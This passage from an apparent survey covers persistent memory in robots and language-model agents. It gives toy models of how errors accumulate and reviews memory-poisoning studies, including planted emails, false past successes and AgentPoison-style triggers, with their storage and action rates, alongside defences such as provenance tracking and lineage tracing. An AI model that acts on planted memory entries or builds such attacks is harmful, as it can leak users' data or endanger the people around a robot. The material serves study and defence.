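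The paper's formula for the combined rule deletes a record only if it meets both conditions, which should leave more records than either rule alone. The table shows fewer, so the program probably deleted records that met either condition. Deleting records by frequency also has a risk that these average scores don't capture. A household robot might go 300 tasks before it urgently needs to know which cupboard holds the bleach.

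### A toy model of the loop

The small model below illustrates how a storage rule can determine where the loop ends up. Its numbers are invented, and it comes from none of the cited papers.

Let w be the share of records in memory that are wrong. For each task, the robot retrieves one record at random. It errs 80 percent of the time if the record is wrong and 20 percent of the time if it is right, so its overall error rate is

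e = 0.8w + 0.2(1 − w) = 0.2 + 0.6w

If the system stores every run, a share e of the new records is wrong. When w is 30 percent, for example, 38 percent of new records are wrong and the share rises. When w is 70 percent, 62 percent of them are wrong and the share falls. It stops changing when the two are equal:

w = 0.2 + 0.6w, so w = 0.5

Half of memory is then wrong, and the robot fails half of its tasks. Now suppose an admission check accepts every correct run and a quarter of the wrong ones. The wrong share among newly stored records becomes 0.25e / (0.25e + 1 − e). Setting this equal to w and substituting for e gives

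0.45w² − 0.70w + 0.05 = 0

The only solution between 0 and 1 is w ≈ 0.075, so about 7.5 percent of memory is wrong. The robot fails 24.5 percent of its tasks, not far above the 20 percent expected with perfect records. A check of this quality is plausible, since AgentDriver's language model let through at least 19 percent of failed runs by the estimate above.

The approach to these values can be very slow, because each new record is a smaller fraction of a growing memory. If the robot starts with 100 correct records and stores everything, the wrong share after memory has grown to n records is approximately

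w = 0.5 − 0.5 × (100 / n)^0.4

It reaches 25 percent at about 570 records but doesn't reach 45 percent until about 32,000. A short experiment could therefore end while the store is still getting worse.

The model assumes that the robot uses one record per task, that every record is equally likely to be used, that no record is deleted or goes out of date, and that the check is equally good whatever memory contains. It reproduces the order of the first three driving results, with fixed correct records best and storing everything worst. But it can't explain why the strict check beat the fixed memory, because it leaves out the benefit of having more good records to match.

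Using several records at once can change the outcome. Suppose the robot retrieves three records and follows the majority. It makes a mistake 90 percent of the time when most of them are wrong, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. If the robot stores every result, the share of wrong records in memory settles near 15 percent when it starts below half and near 85 percent when it starts above half.

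Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, found a similar split in question-answering agents that wrote their answers to a store and never deleted any. The stores began with 90 percent of their records false. Only 3.6 percent of 220 runs ended in a middle range that would have held 20.6 percent if the results had been evenly spread, so an average over the runs describes almost none of them. The runs split because models became more likely to copy a false answer as they retrieved more false records. The last assumption also failed in these experiments, because checking new records for consistency before admitting them favoured the false majority and drove the stores to 99.3 percent false.

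### When a rule produces its own evidence

A system that also derives rules from its stored runs can turn one bad run into general advice. After Thursday, the robot might derive the rule that forks are never in the top drawer. It would then search elsewhere on every later request, so none of those runs would show a fork in the top drawer. If someone deleted the rule and the system derived new rules from the same runs, it could easily produce the same one.

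Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. They break the chance of storing a new bad rule with a bad ancestor into three parts:

P = q × α × η

Here q is the chance that the system derives a rule from runs made with a bad rule in context, α is the chance that the new rule is also bad, and η is the chance that a bad new rule is stored. If these are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, for example, P is 10 percent. Cleaning up the runs lowers q, better reasoning lowers α, and an admission check lowers η.

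Their own method, Anti-Persistence, makes η zero by never storing a rule. It keeps only the runs and their outcomes. For each new task, it either shows the planner similar runs as they are or has a language model turn them into advice, which it discards afterwards. The advice can describe useful action patterns, an overall strategy or mistakes to avoid. To choose among these options, the system scores each one:

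score = average past reward + 0.5 √(ln N / n)

N is the number of similar past tasks it consults, and n is how many of them used that option. The second term favours options with few trials. Reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, minus a small penalty for the extra call to the model.

The paper illustrates this with the task of heating an egg. Memory contains failed runs in which the agent tried to heat a tomato without picking it up, put down a potato before heating it, and searched the cupboards for the microwave. Advice on mistakes to avoid has an average reward of 0.65, and its use in 2 of the 10 similar tasks adds 0.54, for a score of 1.19. The next-best option scores 0.84, so the agent receives three warnings, heats the egg and puts it on the table. The system stores the run but not the warnings.

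### Testing the claim that more memory is worse

The experiments compared four designs. One stored only runs, one stored only rules, one stored both, and Anti-Persistence made rules for a single task. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks before its memory was frozen for testing. The table gives success rates, averaged over three repeats, for two text simulators, with 134 household tasks in ALFWorld and 60 tasks in ScienceWorld.

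| Memory | ALFWorld: Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld: Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld: Gemma-4-31B | ScienceWorld: Llama-4-Scout | ScienceWorld: Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld: Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 70.4% | 72.7% | 9.4% | 27.2% | 44.2% |
| Runs | 41.6% | 84.4% | 96.0% | 20.0% | 43.8% | 51.7% |
| Rules | 42.7% | 84.7% | 92.7% | 18.9% | 34.0% | 46.7% |
| Runs and rules | 33.3% | 81.9% | 95.3% | 7.2% | 36.3% | 56.3% |
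| Anti-Persistence | 54.7% | 96.0% | 97.3% | 30.6% | 52.6% | 54.1% |

The paper's results do not fit a literal reading of its title. Across these two benchmarks and a third, a simulated online shop, the three designs with lasting memory beat the agent without memory in 26 of 27 comparisons. The exception was Llama-4-Scout with runs and rules in ScienceWorld. Anti-Persistence, which had the best average, also accumulates more runs with every round.

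The paper's results support a narrower claim than its title: adding stored rules to stored runs often makes an agent perform worse. Agents with both did worse than agents with runs alone in seven of nine settings. With Llama-4-Scout, performance with the combined memory also declined in the later rounds. Bad rules may not explain the whole loss, because every design had the same limit on context per task, and the rules may have taken up space that more helpful runs could have used.

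Lasting rules did as well or better in some cases. With Gemma-4-31B, storing both rules and runs gave the highest score in ScienceWorld, though its lead over Anti-Persistence was small compared with the variation between repeats. With the same model in ALFWorld, Reflexion, an older method that keeps written reflections on past attempts, scored 98.0 percent and Anti-Persistence scored 97.3 percent. Rules alone also slightly beat runs alone in ALFWorld with the other two models.

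A more direct test of storage compared two versions of an agent that both wrote advice for the current task, but one discarded it afterwards and the other stored it for reuse. In ALFWorld, discarding the advice raised success from 26.7 to 54.7 percent with Llama-4-Scout and from 92.7 to 96.0 percent with Qwen3-Coder-Next. In the online shop, the gains were 12.3 and 6.7 points. This is good evidence that storing the advice was harmful in these settings, but it doesn't show how. The agents may have retrieved bad advice, which is propagation, rather than deriving it anew.

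### The evidence for reproduction

To test whether bad rules lead to more bad rules, Wang and colleagues traced each stored rule to the runs that produced it, then to the older rules in the agent's context during those runs. They flagged a rule if the agent's success rate was at least 5 percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it did not. In most of six settings, rules with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged than rules without one. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout in ALFWorld.

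This is only an association. An agent retrieves rules about a difficult kind of task mostly when it faces that kind of task, so an old rule and its descendant could both look harmful when neither is. The paper gives no group sizes and says nobody has checked these totals against the detailed logs.

A separate experiment deliberately changed the content of rules. On 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web apps, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded in 40 percent with correct skills, 20 percent with incorrect ones and 23 percent with none. It completed about one fewer task with incorrect skills than with no skills. The experiment measured only the immediate effect of the skills and did not derive new ones from the resulting runs.

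Stronger causal evidence that a stored mistake can persist comes from conversations, not robots. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small language models either a correct answer or a nearly identical wrong one, then continued the conversation for 12 turns. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the wrong answer raised the share of replies containing the error by 58.4 percentage points on the next turn but only 4.0 on the twelfth. Direct questions could still bring out the error after it had disappeared from ordinary replies.

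A memory that the system rewrote after each turn gradually lost the error, while a store of separate episodes kept it. An error could also survive outside memory by shaping the user's next question. Restoring the correct memory removed 70.2 percent of the remaining effect, and restoring both the memory and the conversation removed 98.3 percent. For a robot, the room would play the role of the conversation, because it still shows the results of a mistake after someone has corrected the robot's memory.

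### Contamination without an attacker

In all these cases, something in memory was wrong for the task it came from. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), cited in the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found that an agent can also become less safe as it accumulates records of unrelated tasks, even if nobody tampers with them. The study tested software assistants, not robots.

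In one of its examples, an assistant at a medical practice keeps notes on Patient A's diabetes treatment. Months later, Patient B asks about diabetes medication, and the assistant includes details from Patient A's records in its reply, even though the notes are accurate and Patient B isn't trying to get another patient's information. In another example, an assistant uses an old postcode from memory even though the current email thread corrects it.

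Simply counting unsafe actions over time would not show that memory causes them. When the researchers ran an assistant through 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, violations accumulated both with memory and without it. The emails themselves had become more sensitive. The researchers therefore saved copies of memory at different stages and gave each copy the same set of requests, without letting the answers enter memory. They counted a violation as caused by memory if three conditions held:

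- the answer with memory was unsafe,
- the answer to the same request without memory was safe,
- the unsafe content could be traced to a retrieved record.

The rate of such violations tended to rise as memory grew. The tests covered eight memory designs for office assistants, as well as agents with access to a computer's files and passwords. Shuffling the order of past tasks made little difference, so the main cause was what had accumulated in memory. For the agents with computer access, Al-Tawaha and colleagues suggest that a growing memory weakens the influence of safety instructions and makes handling passwords seem routine.

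The size of the effect in normal use is less certain. Much of the testing used requests that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, though randomly chosen requests showed the same trend at lower rates. The measure also counts violations caused by memory without subtracting any cases where remembering a warning prevented an unsafe answer.

A household robot could plausibly make the same kind of mistake, for example by bringing a guest the painkillers that a resident usually takes. But unsafe behavior does not always increase as memory accumulates. *MemEvoBench* (2026) put misleading records into memory from the start, and agents behaved unsafely in 75.9, 75.2 and 80.1 percent of cases over three rounds, with no clear upward trend. When users also gave biased feedback, the rate rose from 71.6 percent in the first round to 84.9 and then 87.8 percent.

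## Poisoned experience

Suppose a visitor leaves a note on the kitchen drawers warning that the top one is broken and must stay shut. A robot that reads the note may leave that drawer alone. If the robot has no lasting memory, the effect ends when someone takes the note down. If it stores the warning, it may still avoid the drawer a month later, when someone looking around the kitchen couldn't tell why.

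If the visitor did this on purpose, it would be memory poisoning, which means deliberately getting misleading records into memory so that they affect later behaviour. Prompt injection instead uses a misleading instruction in a document or web page to influence the agent's current task. The injected instruction has to be in the agent's context each time it takes effect, while a poisoned record has to get into memory only once. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely claims the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but one with memory might store the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice, long after the email has left its context.

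### Three conditions for harm

A planted entry does harm only if the system stores it, retrieves it for a later task, and acts on it. Let s be the chance that the system stores the entry, r the chance that it retrieves a stored entry for a given later task, and a the chance that the agent acts on an entry it has retrieved. The chance that the attack affects that task is then

P = s × r × a

With invented rates of 80 percent for storage, 50 percent for retrieval and 40 percent for action, P, the success rate of the whole attack, is 16 percent. A study that counts stored entries would correctly report 80 percent success for the same attack, and one that counts only tasks in which the planner received the entry would correctly report 40 percent.

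A stored entry also gets more than one chance. If each later task is an independent chance, the probability that the attack affects at least one of n tasks is

s × (1 − (1 − r × a)ⁿ)

For ten tasks at the same rates, this is 0.8 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or about 71 percent. An attack that fails in most tasks can therefore still succeed at least once against most agents that carry out many tasks.

### Routes into memory

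Attacks differ in how much access they need. The most demanding require direct access to the store, which an attacker might have if, for example, another company hosts the database or anyone can edit its documents. An attacker with this access can skip the storage condition.

An attacker can poison an agent's memory through ordinary interaction. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MINJA, an attack that planted lasting records only by sending the agent queries. Robots that learn from conversation have a similar vulnerability. H²-EMV, for example, turns users' feedback into rules about what to remember, so a guest could in principle change what it keeps, though its designers did not test this.

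An agent can also pick up false content while working, from a web page, a file or an image. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and Al Faruque, 2026) tested conversational assistants with five kinds of memory, using images altered too slightly for a person to notice. The attack succeeded in 61.6 percent of cases when the image belonged to an event that the conversation also described, and in 58.4 percent when the topic was new. Robots store images too, but the study did not test robots.

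The last route is misleading experience. Li and colleagues' survey of safety in embodied AI describes an attack called OEP, in which every planted experience is correct where it happened but does not apply elsewhere. The agent generalises these experiences into a rule that causes failures. For example, leaving a cupboard of cleaning products unlocked does no harm in a flat without children. A system that derived "cupboards can stay unlocked" from several such runs would have a dangerous rule, even though every record behind it was true and would pass a check on whether the run succeeded.

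*MemForm* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on how agents form memories, reports that fabricated evidence also works against agents that only store and retrieve episodes, without deriving rules from them.

### MPBench: what "attack success" counts

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 test cases in six attack classes. The attacker is an outsider who can't read or edit the agent's memory, pose as the user, or see the agent's reasoning. The paper tests two software agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, on work such as handling files, email and calendars. Both agents ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available OpenAI model.

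In each case, the agent does a task with material that contains the misleading content. The researchers then inspect its memory and, in a new session, give it a related request. They report two measures:

- The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of cases in which the content, or a paraphrase of it, entered memory.
- The retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of those stored entries that then influenced the agent's response in the new session.

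The average ASR was 50.46 percent and the average RSR was 41.05 percent. Despite their names, ASR measures only storage, and RSR measures changed behaviour, not just retrieval. The rate for the whole attack is their product, shown in the columns headed "both" below.

| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: acted on, if stored | OpenClaw: both | HERMES: stored | HERMES: acted on, if stored | HERMES: both |
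|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that depends on a later reply | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| False fact of a kind the agent normally keeps | 8% | 6% | under 1% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
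| Bad step in a task that becomes a skill | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 5% | 67% | 65% | 43% |

The headline averages combine very different results for the two agents. The whole attack worked in about 5 percent of cases on OpenClaw and 43 percent on HERMES, although both ran on the same language model. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents handle memory. HERMES stores information more readily and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, which helps it with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the agent decides to, so a stored entry may never come up.

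The last two attack classes are the closest to the workflows that robots learn from past runs. HERMES can turn a completed task into a reusable skill and revise the skill after each use. It treats every step that ran without an error as confirmed. Dash and colleagues warn that this could entrench a harmful step as later steps come to depend on it. MPBench checks only one later session, so it doesn't measure how entrenched the step can become. RoboRSI, which builds compound skills from steps that recur in successful runs, could have the same weakness if a harmful step occurred in every run without making any of them fail.

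These results may not hold for other models. In some areas, including email and web browsing, the researchers also gave the agent the misleading material as a labelled block of text. In normal use, the agent would fetch that material itself.

### MemoryDojo: the same text in five memory systems

Unlike MPBench, which combines retrieval and action in one number, MemoryDojo reports them separately and tests each agent over a whole series of tasks. Yang and colleagues built 155 such series from office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. The main test used 93 of them. In each, misleading text appeared once, in a tool's output during the first task. The agent then continued through 2 to 34 more tasks with no further action by the attacker.

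The table shows results for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna. "Stored" includes any trace of the text. For the last column, a language model first refined the wording for each memory system over several rounds of trials.

| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Acted on, share of later tasks | Runs affected at least once | Acted on, refined wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
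| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% |

Four of the five systems stored the planted text almost every time, yet the agents acted on it in at most 21 percent of later tasks. Inspecting memory alone would have made Graphiti look as vulnerable as A-MEM. Graphiti keeps whole episodes but returns short facts about relationships, and in one banking run those facts left out the planted text even though it was still stored word for word. A-MEM searches notes on whole sessions, so the text came up far more often. Mem0 extracts individual facts from each session and often dropped the text before storing it.

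Refining the wording mostly affected how often the agent acted on the text after retrieving it. With Letta, that rate rose from 24 to 64 percent, while the share of runs that stored the text fell slightly and retrieval rose by about 7 points. A low success rate for a simple attack is therefore weak evidence that a memory system is safe.

The results for Letta also show where the formula for repeated chances fails. With the original wording, Letta's agents acted on the planted text in 15.3 percent of later tasks, but these tasks all fell within 16.7 percent of runs. When the text affected a run, it usually affected much of that run. A-MEM had a somewhat higher rate per task, but its affected tasks were spread over almost half of its runs.

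Some attacks had little effect at first and more later. With A-MEM and the refined wording, the agent followed the text immediately in 19 percent of runs but acted on it in 44 percent of later tasks. With Graphiti, the agent followed the text immediately in only 4 percent of runs but at least once later in 30 percent. Watching only the session in which the text arrived would have missed most of the affected runs.

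The planted content also spread to new records. Yang and colleagues traced each retrieval to its source. With the original wording, 18 to 40 percent of the later tasks in which the system retrieved planted content involved entries it had written or rewritten after the first session. With the refined wording, 37 to 63 percent did. Deleting only the original entry would have left those copies in place.

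A fuller memory weakened the attack. In another test, the agents first received about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation and then worked on tasks from several areas. The share of later tasks in which they acted on the planted text ranged from zero with Letta to 5.3 percent with Memora. But because the runs were long, the text still affected 45 percent of Memora's runs at least once. A robot that has worked in a home for months would also have a full memory, but its records would be less varied than these conversations, so a planted record might face less competition.

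### Planted successes

Agents that learn from experience treat past successes as examples to copy. Srivastava and He (2025) report in *MemoryGraft* that an agent will also imitate planted successes. They tested a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o whose memory held 110 records, 10 of them planted. On 12 ordinary requests, 23 of the 48 records it retrieved were planted, so 9 percent of the memory supplied 48 percent of the examples.

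The paper concludes that the agent went on to adopt the unsafe habits in those records, but it measured only which records the agent retrieved. Other work makes such imitation plausible. Xiong and colleagues' driving agent copied retrieved records, and in MPBench the agents acted on 12 to 35 percent of the false successes they had stored. The MPBench rates also suggest that agents often retrieve a planted success without copying it.

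### Tests on embodied systems

In *AgentPoison*, the best-known test close to robotics, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) added 20 records to the 23,000 stored experiences of a driving planner. When a request contained a phrase they had chosen, the attack produced its intended final effect, such as a collision, in 55 to 60 percent of tests. The abstract gives an average success rate of over 80 percent, but this matches the rate at which all the retrieved records were planted ones, which was 78 to 84 percent for the driving planner. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* repeats the higher figure as the attack's success rate. The test also assumed that the attacker could write to the memory directly, so it doesn't show how often an outsider could get such records stored.

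Later work on driving agents has not settled that question. *FuncPoison* (2025) used recorded road scenes to attack the same driving planner and one other, but it tampered with the library of functions the agents call, not their memory. The memory-poisoning studies that Li and colleagues list in their 2026 survey cover driving, healthcare and general language-model agents.

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of memory poisoning on a physical robot. Researchers have attacked physical robot arms in other ways. In TrojanRobot, for example, which Li and colleagues also describe, the attackers tampered with a vision-language model that the robot used for perception. That fault is in the model's weights, so clearing the robot's memory would not remove it.

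Tests in *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) suggest that a robot will act on a memory that someone has replaced. Researchers swapped the stored history of a robot's action policy during a task. Right after an early swap, the policy's next movements did not yet show which target it would choose, but in all 24 continuations with each history, the robot later went to the target recorded in that history. Because the researchers made the swap themselves, the tests do not show whether an outsider could plant a false memory.

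The specific dangers for household robots are therefore inferred. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (2026) warns that a poisoned entry could misinform a robot about a user's preference, an object's location, what a tool can do or a safety rule. In current designs, such an entry could influence the robot's actions. BrainMem, for example, begins its planner's prompt with stored guidelines to follow. This is closer to how HERMES uses memory than to how OpenClaw does. Nobody has measured how often a planted guideline would affect what a robot does.

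An attack on a robot's memory could be weaker or stronger than the same attack on a software agent, because of the robot's physical surroundings. As with outdated records, a robot can correct a false location planted in its memory when it looks there, but a false warning to stay away from a place keeps it from checking. A planted instruction can also have physical effects that remain after the memory is corrected, such as fumes from mixing two cleaning products.

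## Checking, tracing and removing bad records

A false warning that the top drawer is locked could come from a visitor's note, or from a drawer that jammed while the robot was pulling on it. Software or a person could catch the warning when the robot stores it, when a planner retrieves it, when the robot acts on it, or after it has caused a failure. Different checks work at each point, and each can miss some false records.

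| Check | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source, before storage | A stranger's claim presented as the robot's own experience | A sensor error; a lie from a trusted user |
| Outcome, before storage | A failed run recorded as a success | A harmful step in a run that succeeded |
| Current scene, before use | A moved object; a planted false location | A false preference or safety rule; a false warning to stay away |
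| Limits on movement, during use | Excessive speed or a forbidden command, whatever prompted it | A permitted movement with the wrong object |
| Links between records, after harm | Runs and rules that grew out of a bad record | Influences that nobody logged; effects on the room |

### Before storage

A source check records where a claim came from. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) describes a memory for software agents that stores four extra fields with each entry: which agent wrote it, through which interface, how far the system trusted that agent at the time, and every later change. If an agent turns out to be compromised, an operator can isolate everything it wrote. In one test, an agent behaved normally and then began writing contradictory entries. Its trust score fell by 72 percent, but only as the bad entries accumulated. On a robot, these fields would show whether a message came from the drawer's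 controller or from a note taped to the drawer. They wouldn't catch the jam, because the controller is a legitimate source.

Judging a claim by its content is riskier, because a planted entry that sounds confident can earn high trust. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) proposes capping trust by source:

trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

If the visitor's note scores 0.9 for content and 0.2 for source, its trust is 0.2. Entries derived from the note are also capped at 0.2, so rewording the note doesn't raise its trust. This method also comes from work on software agents.

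An outcome check tests whether a run succeeded, as in RoboRSI's trials of new skills. It is weaker if the agent that did the task also writes the test. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robot agents that improve their own skills, recommends never using such a test to decide when practice ends unless an independent check confirms the result. It also recommends setting up each evaluation without relying on the agent's own resets. Otherwise an agent might leave a drawer slightly open before every trial and never find out that it can't open a closed one.

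A test written in hindsight can also be useless during the next run if it relies on information the robot won't have yet. In *Innata-0* (2026), an agent reviews past runs to learn the signs of failure, but each sign must be something the robot can observe at the moment of the check. The system numbers the versions of its checking and recovery skills and uses the latest validated pair throughout a run, so an operator can tell which version was in use when something went wrong.

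### Skill-V: skills that evidence can refute

Ma, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-V*, treat each stored skill as a claim that later runs can refute. A skill has a written procedure, a version number and, once the system has suitable evidence, a rubric. The rubric lists when the skill applies and what should be observable if the agent follows it. Each run receives a score:

q = (weight of the criteria the run met) / (weight of all criteria that applied)

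A run passes if q is at least 0.7 and it violates no hard constraint. Suppose a skill for putting away cutlery weights opening the drawer at 3, placing the item inside at 5 and closing the drawer at 2. A run that does everything except close the drawer has a q of 8/10 and passes.

The system compares this verdict with the actual result. If the run passed but the task failed, the rubric may be too lenient, perhaps because the task required a closed drawer. If the run failed the rubric but the task succeeded, the rubric may be too strict. A language model then proposes a revision, and the system tests it on stored runs. Compared with the old rubric, the new one must not

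- disagree with the actual results more often,
- reject a larger share of successful runs, or
- have lower balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones.

A mismatch doesn't prove that a particular skill caused the result, so the system uses it only to choose which skills to re-examine.

The tests used ALFWorld's text version and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The agent's model, Qwen2.5-7B, was also trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning, so its weights changed along with the agent's memory. With Skill-V, the agent reached 95.3 percent success in ALFWorld and 85.9 percent in WebShop. SkillRL, which trains in a similar way but mainly adds skills, reached 89.9 and 72.7 percent. Skill1 scored higher than Skill-V in ALFWorld, at 97.5 percent, but lower in WebShop, at 82.9 percent. Skill1's ALFWorld library held 5,000 skills, while Skill-V's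 held about 200.

| Version of Skill-V | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| Library never changes | 73.4% |
| Adds skills, revises none | 68.8% |
| Adds skills, revises only after failures | 67.2% |
| Adds and revises skills, without the test on stored runs | 75.0% |
| Full system | 95.3% |

These gaps probably exaggerate what the library contributed. When Ma and colleagues kept the fully trained model fixed and changed only its library, it scored 78.6 percent with no skills, 89.0 percent with the initial library and 95.3 percent with the final one. The final library thus added about 6 points over the initial one. The other versions scored at least 20 points below the full system, and all of them did worse than an agent trained by reinforcement learning without skills (77.6 percent). Much of the difference must come from how well the models themselves trained.

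The test on stored runs filtered out bad revisions. The system accepted 10 revisions with the test and 46 without it. Of those 46, 9 made a rubric worse on at least one measure, and only 27 would have met all the conditions for acceptance. A separate filter decides whether a skill suits the task, because similar tasks can have opposite goals. A language model judged 29.6 percent of retrieved skills clearly inapplicable. The success rate was 89.1 percent without this model and 71.9 percent with similarity search alone.

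The same test could preserve an outdated rule. Suppose a rule directs the robot to skip the top drawer, and the stored evidence is eight successful runs from when that drawer was locked. Someone then unlocks it and moves the forks there, and the ninth run fails. The old rubric is now wrong about one run in nine. A revision that requires trying the top drawer would reject all eight earlier successes, so it would fail the test. A narrower revision, which applies the rule only while the drawer is locked, might pass. Skill-V limits how many runs it stores, so the old evidence would eventually disappear, but ALFWorld and WebShop don't test this kind of change.

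### Before use

A robot can avoid using outdated records by letting them expire or by checking them before use. World Action Agent, a system in Qin and colleagues' survey, does both. Its stored advice expires when the scene changes, and the system compares advice with the current scene before using it. Expiry is safe but can discard advice that is still correct.

*Old Is Not False* (2026) shows that a newer record can even be wrong while an older one is right. Suppose a robot sees a closed drawer at 9:00. It opens the drawer, sees it open at 9:05, and closes it at 9:10 without looking. The image from 9:00 is correct again, and the one from 9:05 is not. Since opening and closing undo each other, a record from time t is still valid at time q if

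the number of openings and closings between t and q is even.

That number is two for the first image and one for the second. The method gets it from the log of the robot's actions, so the robot doesn't have to look again. The work uses AI2-THOR, a 3D household simulator, and assumes that only the robot changes the scene. In a home, people also open drawers, and the log doesn't include their actions.

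A robot can instead treat a remembered place as a candidate and check it. *OVAL* (2026) takes this approach for robots that search for objects. In a 3D simulator, the full system found its target in 58.2 percent of searches. Removing one of the three factors that guide its exploration lowered this to between 54.3 and 56.7 percent, but those comparisons don't measure what checking adds. In *Learning to Live* (2026), a retrieved image only gives the robot a destination. The robot goes there, examines the current scene and stores the new images as evidence.

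*CarryOn* (2026) makes memory updates compulsory. Whenever an observation reveals new contents, the software rejects the next plan unless it includes an update. In the paper's example, memory places a Rubik's cube on a garage bench, but the cube is on the dining table. The robot checks the bench, corrects the entry, finds the cube and records its location, so it can go straight to the table next time. *HoloAgent-0* (2026) also revises memory after the robot moves objects and after a user corrects it. A user can correct a false preference, which no camera could detect, but a malicious guest could plant one the same way.

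A record that keeps the robot away from the top drawer prevents such visits, so the robot would have to try the drawer occasionally despite the record. That is reasonable for a drawer but not for a hot stove.

A robot that checks a remembered fact with its sensors may still be unable to confirm it or rule it out. *Epistemic Memory*, by Ho, Peng and colleagues, gives the example of a robot that learned to tell objects apart by colour and then has to work where only depth or heat sensing is reliable. It may still remember a red ball but have no way to confirm the colour. The paper proposes that memory track which distinctions the robot's current sensors can make, so that being unable to check a record doesn't count as evidence for or against it.

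### Checks outside memory

Some checks still work if every record is wrong. *ROSClaw* (2026) describes a system that connects a language model to ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software. Before passing on a command, the system checks it against a list of permitted actions and against limits of 1.0 metre per second for driving and 1.5 radians per second for turning. One experimental condition removes the speed limits from the model's prompt, but the software still enforces them. A planted record with a false speed limit would therefore not change the limit the software enforces. The speed limits would not stop the robot from carrying bleach to the wrong room at a permitted speed.

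A planner misled by memory may also misjudge whether it has finished, so Thea, the system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), tests success independently. The paper compares Thea with other planners on physical robots, with 20 attempts per method at each of two easier levels and 15 at the hardest, where the robot had to fetch an object from one workspace and deliver it to another. Thea and the competing planners used the same tools, and the decision model was GPT-5.5. The trials compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the success test.

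SafeMem, from *Safe Task Planning with Long-Term Graph Memory for Embodied Agents* (2026), predicts the risks of a plan and replans to avoid them. It is less independent of memory than the other two, because it uses a graph memory to account for hazards outside the robot's current view. The paper reports better safety and task completion than planners based on vision-language models, both on IS-Bench, a household safety benchmark, and on physical robots. It also notes that SafeMem can't predict hazards the robot has never observed, such as hidden objects. A false record that a stove is off could presumably make both the risk prediction and the plan wrong.

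### Tracing a false record

Suppose that the top drawer jams on Monday and the controller wrongly reports a lock. By Wednesday, memory contains four related entries:

| Entry | Content | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| A | Monday: top drawer locked (false) | Controller message |
| B | Tuesday: skipped the top drawer, found a fork in the bottom one; success | Robot's run, with A in the planner's prompt |
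| C | Rule: get cutlery from the bottom drawer | Derived from B |
| D | Wednesday: found a spoon in the bottom drawer; success | Robot's run, with C in the planner's prompt |

On Thursday the user opens the top drawer without difficulty and deletes A. The robot still avoids that drawer, because rule C doesn't mention a lock. If the user deletes C as well, the system can derive it again from B and D. An outcome check wouldn't remove B and D, since both runs succeeded.

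To find all four entries, an operator needs to know which records the system used to write each rule and which were in the planner's prompt during each run. C was derived from B, and many systems could log that link when they write a rule. Record A influenced the robot's choice on Tuesday but was not used to write B, so that connection is lost unless the system logged what it retrieved. With both types of link, the operator can follow the chain from A to D.

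The operator could keep the true sightings of cutlery in the bottom drawer from B and D, stop using the two runs as evidence for rules, and withdraw C until other runs support it. Deleting the whole chain would lose those sightings. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes software that does parts of this. Zep Agent Skills links each field of a skill to the runs behind it, and withdraws the skill from search if someone deletes one of those runs. Another method traces which actions depended on a faulty memory, keeps whatever has independent support and recomputes the rest, though some errors still come back.

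The survey also cites a study of agents that repeatedly derived new skills from their runs. Removing the harmful original skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill descended from them recovered more, but not all of it. The researchers could trace those descendants only because they knew exactly which skills came from which.

Thorough deletion can destroy a lot of useful memory. LinEra, another system in the survey, counts everything the writing model could see as a source of the new entry. When someone deletes a source, LinEra makes all its recorded descendants unreadable. If each source has a 1 percent chance of deletion, an entry with n sources is lost with probability

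1 − 0.99ⁿ

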